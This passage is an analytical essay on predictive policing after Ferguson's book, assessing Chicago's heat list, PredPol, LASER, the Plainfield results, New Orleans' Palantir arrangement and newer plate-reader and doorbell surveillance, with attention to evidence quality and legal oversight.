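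This objection is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. The review relies on the second-hand story of the officers who never left their box and on Shreveport, where the forecasts prompted officers to question local people rather than ignore them. The process also began before the software. Greenfield traces it to 1950, when William Parker, the new police chief in Los Angeles, spread his officers across the city in radio cars.

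### From how the tools work to how police use them

Most reviewers admired the book as a survey. Library Journal called it indispensable for criminal justice researchers, and Greenfield, who disliked the prose, knew of no single volume that summarised the issues better. *Five Ethical Challenges* calls it "seminal". Law professors used its ideas as well as its facts. Selbst, for example, took up the "small data doctrine". The book also won a PROSE Award in 2018.

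Shmatko made the most useful criticism of the book's evidence. Ferguson did no fieldwork and drew on published research and journalism, and the book moves quickly from city to city. Because few people had studied how police used the tools, he often had to rely on what designers and engineers said about them. Shmatko felt he was reading about how each device was supposed to work, with little about what officers did with it day to day. This matters for the remedies because a police chief cannot defend a tool's outputs without knowing what officers do with them.

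Brayne's *Predict and Surveil* (2020) supplied much of what was missing. She spent a long time with the Los Angeles police and had access at every level of the department. In his review, *Nightmarish Implements* (2021), Stephen Galoob called her book the best account of how technology influences policing on the ground. Ferguson had already used her earlier research in his chapter on data mining, so the two books are not entirely independent.

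Brayne's account of Operation LASER shows how police attention could raise a person's risk score. Econlib's *Big Brother Is Watching You*, another review, reports that a person got five points for gang membership and five for prior convictions. Contacts with the police also earned points, so a stop prompted by a high score could push the score higher. Brayne also found that Palantir's system drew on the searches officers ran in it, so looking someone up could create data about them. She devoted a chapter to officers' objections to being tracked, which supports what Ferguson says about resistance to blue data.

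Galoob uses Brayne's findings to make the legal worry more specific. Suppose everything an officer knows about a man falls short of reasonable suspicion, and the officer enters the same facts into a program, which rates the man as suspicious. Galoob thinks a court would very likely find reasonable suspicion because of the rating, even though it adds no new facts. He also imagines an officer who stops someone at random and afterwards finds facts in a database that would have justified the stop. Galoob believes current law would almost certainly accept this. That claim seems too strong, because *Terry* requires judges to consider the facts available to the officer at the moment of the stop. The more realistic danger is that the officer falsely claims to have known the facts before the stop. Brayne says that big data makes this easier, but her research did not establish that it happens.

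Her recommendations are close to Ferguson's. Police should have to justify a surveillance tool before they deploy it widely, and people should be able to see and contest the data that private companies hold about them. She adds that departments should judge themselves less by arrests and more by how many serious crimes they solve and whether racial inequality falls.

### Local votes and outright bans

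Some local governments wrote the accountability moment into law. When Ferguson wrote for Slate in 2017, he could name only a few places with civilian oversight of new police technology, including Somerville, Massachusetts, and Santa Clara, California. The American Civil Liberties Union was promoting a model law, and Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and Boston were among the cities that adopted such rules. Typically, the police must publish a report on a tool's likely effects and a policy for its use, and elected officials must vote in public on the tool before the police can buy it. New York City's version, passed in 2020, is weaker. The police must publish their policies and take comments, but the council does not vote on each tool.

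Baltimore shows both the value and the limits of such a law. When surveillance planes first flew over the city in 2016, nobody had told the mayor or the council. The city's spending board approved the 2020 flights in a public vote, but a federal court still found that the program violated the Fourth Amendment. A majority can openly approve a tool that invades everyone's privacy, or one that mostly burdens a minority. Voters can also loosen the rules, as San Franciscans did in March 2024 when they passed a measure that lets police try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

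A ban takes the decision away from the police chief. In June 2020 Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Oakland's council voted unanimously in January 2021 to ban both predictive policing and biometric surveillance. Oakland already had an oversight law, so a city can combine the two approaches, using public review for most tools and banning those it will not accept. But a ban depends on how the banned practice is defined. A department can give up "predictive policing" and still send patrols to last month's hot spots, using a map an analyst drew by hand.

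The European Union's AI Act shows how much a ban's effect can depend on its wording. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or on personality traits. Systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime remain legal if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Place-based prediction mostly falls outside the ban. A heat list that ranked people automatically and sent the results straight to patrol cars would probably be illegal. If an officer reviewed each score and added other information, the department could argue that it did not rely solely on profiling, and a court would have to examine how much the review changed.

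## What happened to the programs, and did the book's predictions come true?

The book ends by predicting that data would help police identify risks better but would not tell them what to do about those risks. Events in Chicago soon confirmed the second part. The first part is harder to judge, and the book's most striking evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

### The heat list's 80 percent

Ferguson called the heat list "tragically accurate". Over Mother's Day weekend in 2016, 51 people were shot in Chicago, and 80 percent of them were on the list. On Memorial Day that year, 78 percent of the 64 victims were on it.

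These percentages are recall, the share of actual victims who were on the list. A list of everyone in Chicago would have scored 100 percent. Precision, the share of listed people who became victims, depends on the list's length. Eighty percent of 51 is about 41 people. If the list had 1,400 names, as the book says, about 3 percent of the people on it became victims in a single weekend, which would be an astonishing forecast. If it had 400,000 names, about 1 in 10,000 did.

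The longer list is almost certainly the right one. The nearest available count is from three months later, in August 2016, when the police last updated the scores. Those scores covered 398,684 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The police released a version without names in 2017 after a legal fight with the Chicago Sun-Times. Using that data, The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores accounted for less than 20 percent of the city's gun violence in 2016. Those 1,400 people could hardly have made up four-fifths of the victims on two separate weekends.

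An algorithm was hardly needed to compile a list that long. RAND researchers found that 79 percent of the people murdered in Chicago in the year beginning March 2013 already had a criminal history.

The scores did have some predictive value. Chicago has about 2.7 million people, so on that weekend a listed person was more than 20 times as likely to be a victim as an unlisted one. The forecast was also far more precise for people with the highest scores. The New York Times reported that over a third of the people with the maximum score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016, though this overstates the forecast's accuracy a little because some scores had gone up after the person was shot. Police could have a short list that was often right but missed most of the violence, or a list that included most victims but was too long to act on. Officials tended to talk as if they had one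 list that was often right and also included most victims.

It is also unclear how much the formula added to common knowledge. Upturn's *How Strategic Is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List*, a research group's analysis of the same data, found that age accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in scores. Nobody over 30 scored 480 or more. The police said people came to their attention at a score of 250, but 287,404 people scored higher than that, about 24 for every officer in the department.

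### A list without instructions

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), RAND's evaluation of the list's first version, followed 426 people whom the police listed in March 2013. This early formula counted only how often someone's fellow arrestees, or those people's fellow arrestees, had been murdered. Over the next year, 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list, which was about 0.7 percent of the victims and also about 0.7 percent of the people listed. The murder rate among listed people was still nearly 50 times the rate for the whole city, though a rate based on three deaths is very uncertain.

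To find out whether being listed made people safer, the researchers compared listed people with people who had similarly high scores but whom the police had left off the list, adjusting for age, arrests and other differences. Listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this finding rested on only nine people. The police attributed it to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting.

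The city had about four fewer homicides a month after the list began, but the decline had started earlier. When the researchers reran the calculation with a false starting date in each of the previous six months, they found a drop every time.

District commanders received no specific guidance on what to do with the names. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's CompStat meetings, and more than two-thirds didn't mention the list. Most districts just told officers to contact the people on it. Ferguson's closing prediction describes almost exactly this failure, and the evaluation appeared a year before his book.

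The police replied that the study was out of date because they had already moved on to the fifth version. Later versions used more information and may well have predicted better, but the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five.

The inspector general's review, published in January 2020, also found basic faults in how the police ran the program. They did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, when a new model replaced them. Arrests raised a person's score even if a court later acquitted them, while a gunshot victim with no arrest record received no score. One district commander guessed that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data listed 16.3 percent as confirmed gang members.

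Police attention could also put someone in danger. Kelly Hayes, who interviewed Ferguson for Truthout's podcast *Movement Memos* in early 2024, recounts the case of Robert McDaniel, a Chicago man whose record consisted of marijuana and dice games. The police put him on the list and watched him closely. People in his neighbourhood shot him on two occasions. McDaniel believes they did so because the police contact made them think he was an informant, which would mean the forecast helped cause the shootings it was supposed to prevent.

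Chicago ended the program on November 1, 2019. Ferguson told Hayes that community protest had led the police to shut it down. The loss of funding probably mattered at least as much. Federal grants had paid $3.8 million for the models, and the last grant expired that September. The department had no plan to continue without the grants and the outside researchers who calculated the scores, and it did not have a copy of the algorithm.

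Another Chicago project came closer to what Ferguson wanted. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) built on a model they had developed to find men at high risk of gun violence and refer them to READI Chicago, which offered paid work and therapy without the police. Of the 500 people their later model ranked highest, almost 13 percent were shot within 18 months, which is good evidence that data can identify people in serious danger. It is less clear that READI reduced violence. In a randomised trial with about 2,500 men, serious violence did not clearly fall overall, although the men offered the program had fewer arrests for shootings and murders.

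### PredPol and LASER in Los Angeles

The best evidence for PredPol came from people with an interest in it. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) reported the main results of the Los Angeles trial that compared the algorithm with human crime analysts. They also ran a test in Kent, England, where they kept the forecasts from officers so that patrols could not affect the result. Across the tests, the algorithm's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent. Patrols that followed the analysts reduced it by less than half as much, and that reduction could have been due to chance.

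The forecasting result is the more convincing of the two. The researchers showed that the algorithm's patrols had some effect, but they did not prove that these patrols prevented more crime than the analysts' patrols, because the difference between the two could be due to chance. The paper's authors included Mohler and Brantingham, who had a stake in PredPol, and Sean Malinowski of the Los Angeles police.

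Other experiments gave mixed results. RAND found no significant fall in property crime in Shreveport. In Philadelphia, researchers sent marked police cars to predicted areas and saw 31 percent less property crime, though the number of crimes was small, and no difference in violent crime. Both studies appear in a review that Youngsub Lee of University College London presented at a workshop in June 2024, according to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024). Lee and his colleagues examined 161 studies of place-based prediction. Only six were randomised tests in real policing, and their findings ranged from no effect to a moderate one. The other 155 mostly measured how well a model fitted past crimes.

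After eight years of using PredPol, Los Angeles, the city where it began, could not determine whether it worked. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General examined PredPol and Operation LASER in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* reports that the department's data was too poor to show how either program had affected crime.

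LASER did worse. Ferguson told the 2024 workshop that its points system had little basis in social science. The inspector general had found that officers awarded points inconsistently and that some "chronic offenders" had no points at all and were listed because someone had suggested their names. A sizeable number had no arrests for violent or gun crimes. The police chief, Michel Moore, suspended the chronic-offender part of LASER in August 2018 and cancelled it in April 2019, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program*.

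PredPol lasted a year longer. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Moore defended the idea of directing patrols by location and announced changes to the program in October 2019. He ended it in April 2020, citing the pandemic's strain on the budget. Activists had campaigned against the software for years, but the department never conceded that it was biased or inaccurate.

### Plainfield and the end of PredPol

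The worst result came from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with the crimes people reported to the police. A forecast counted as correct if the predicted type of crime took place in the box during a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. Fewer than 100 forecasts were correct, a success rate below half of one percent. The rate was 0.1 percent for burglary, the crime on which the company had built its reputation.

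The journalists left out the 129 boxes that police cars had visited, since a patrol might have prevented the predicted crime. Including them made no significant difference. Some crimes will have gone unreported, but counting them could not have raised the figure from half of one percent to a useful level.

The rate was low largely because the software produced about 80 forecasts a day, while Plainfield never recorded more than 22 crimes of any kind in one day. Most forecasts were therefore bound to be wrong, however good the model was. The test also measured only precision, whereas Ferguson's Chicago figures measured only recall. To find out whether PredPol was worse than a crime analyst, somebody would have had to give an analyst the same number of boxes on the same days. But precision matters to an officer deciding whether to drive to a box, and in Plainfield an officer could have visited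 200 boxes without coming across a predicted crime.

Plainfield's police said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols, but the company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the forecast boxes and described a robbery ten feet from one. The department had paid $20,500 for the first year. Captain David Guarino thought the money might have done more good in the department's summer mentoring program for children.

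The Markup also asked the other 37 departments in its earlier investigation of PredPol whether they could name an arrest that resulted directly from a forecast, and none could. The patrols were meant to deter crime rather than catch people in the act, so the lack of arrests doesn't by itself show that they failed. But it left departments with no visible successes, and very few had kept records that might have shown a deterrent effect.

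PredPol, by then called Geolitica, was closing at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system, hired Geolitica's engineers, took over its customers and was buying some of its intellectual property. SoundThinking said it was not buying any of the crime prediction code. It did not need the code because it had bought HunchLab in 2018 and already sold police a tool for planning patrols. Geolitica's customers moved to that tool, so place-based prediction continued after the company closed.

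### New Orleans and the missing public

The book presented New Orleans as the more successful alternative to Chicago. From 2011 to 2014 the city's homicides fell by 21.9 percent, a better result than in Baltimore, St. Louis, Newark or Detroit, and murders involving gangs or similar groups fell by 55 percent. Ferguson gave much of the credit to the services the city funded after Palantir's analysis showed where the risks were.

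It is impossible to tell from the figures how much Palantir contributed. New Orleans adopted 29 programs, including mentoring, job training and help for people leaving prison, while a special police unit brought charges against 110 gang members. Any of these, or something else, might have reduced the killing. Homicides rose again in 2015 and 2016, before the book came out.

In February 2018, four months after the book's publication, the journalist Ali Winston revealed in The Verge that Palantir had been working with the New Orleans police since 2012. Hardly anyone in the city had known, and even members of the city council were unaware. Palantir provided its software free, as a charitable gift to the mayor's anti-violence program, so the arrangement did not go through the usual public purchasing process. The city let the agreement lapse within weeks of the report.

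This was a serious problem for the book's best example. New Orleans had used the results as Ferguson recommended, by paying for remedies that did not involve the police, but it had skipped the public questioning he also considered essential. The case also exposed a gap in his advice, because questions meant for a chief who is thinking of buying a tool are easy to avoid when a company gives the tool away.

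### Ferguson's change of view

In 2018 Ferguson still largely assumed that the forecasts were accurate. He recalled his joke about predictive policing without the policing and told Apolitical that the prediction was not the problem, because "we're very good at that now".

By 2023 he was criticising the prediction too. When told about the Plainfield results, he said the timing was flawed, because the software was supposed to put officers in the right place at the right time, not predict a crime at some point during a whole shift. In the early 2024 interview with Hayes, he said police had been experimenting with both place-based and person-based prediction for a decade and "largely failing". He said departments could not show that the forecasts were accurate or that crime had fallen, and many officers had never wanted them. He called Chicago's scores largely arbitrary, because nobody had established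 what a difference between two scores meant. Nobody had shown that any person-based strategy worked in practice at scale, according to a paper for the National Academies workshop that June.

This was a real change from "tragically accurate", and the evidence justified it. But "failed" can mean either that the predictions were inaccurate or that they didn't reduce crime. The Los Angeles trial and the later Chicago research suggest that data can rank places and people by risk better than chance, and sometimes better than an analyst. Police departments mostly failed to turn those rankings into less crime. John Hollywood, one of the RAND researchers, told the workshop that Chicago's scores were too general to guide a response. People face gun violence for many different reasons, and the danger can rise within days, while the scores stayed the same for months or years.

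### Cameras, plate readers and platforms

Police departments that stopped using forecasts kept using data. Ferguson described to Hayes a third kind of prediction, in which software checks live data for patterns that someone has defined as suspicious. A camera system can alert police to movement in a park after closing time, or count the visitors to a house where they suspect drug dealing. License plate readers can pick out a car whose journeys resemble a drug courier's. Ferguson expected this kind of prediction to fail too.

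Companies are also combining these tools. PredPol sold one product, and a city could cancel it without changing much else. SoundThinking now offers gunshot detection, patrol planning and a search system for investigators, while Axon stores the video from its body cameras and sells software to analyse it. Such a company will be much harder to replace, and Ferguson worries that it will understand a department's data better than the chief does.

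Licence-plate readers have spread fastest. By 2025, Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, had cameras in more than 5,000 American communities, and police in one place could often search records from many others. That May, the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. A town that approves a few cameras to find stolen cars may not expect police in another state to use them for other purposes.

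The US Border Patrol has used such records to decide whom to stop. In November 2025 the journalists Byron Tau and Garance Burke reported that it was monitoring millions of drivers, many of them far from any border. An algorithm flagged cars based on their origin, destination and route. Agents could then ask local police to pull a car over, and the officer would give an ordinary reason such as speeding or tinted windows. The book describes a very similar scenario, in which a forecast leads to a traffic stop but never comes up in court.

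It also has the same problem with false positives as the heat list. Suppose 100 cars in every million are carrying drugs, and an algorithm flags 90 of them and 1 percent of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 innocent drivers. The agency can truthfully say that it catches 90 percent of couriers, even though fewer than one stop in 100 will find drugs.

### From police data to personal data

Ferguson's 2026 book, *Your Data Will Be Used Against You*, shifts the focus from information police collect to information people create about themselves. While writing it, he described to Hayes a well-off household with an Amazon Echo in the kitchen and a Ring camera at the door. Amazon also knows what the family reads and buys. Most people wouldn't let the government install these devices, but they buy them from a company that has to hand over its records if a judge signs a warrant. A phone can also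 show where its owner went and what they searched for. Ferguson thinks such records could be especially dangerous for protesters and people seeking abortions.

The shift puts wealthier people at more risk, because the connected devices in their homes fill part of the data hole that had kept them out of police records. Poorer and more heavily policed neighbourhoods gain little from this, since their residents also carry phones, and the street cameras and arrest records remain.

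It also makes the earlier remedies harder to apply. A city can refuse to buy a forecasting program or cancel a contract for plate readers, but it has no contract to cancel when its residents buy the doorbells. Residents' objections can still matter to the companies. A Super Bowl advertisement for a Ring feature that used neighbours' cameras to find lost dogs alarmed many viewers. Ring then dropped, in February 2026, a planned partnership that would have let police request doorbell video through Flock.
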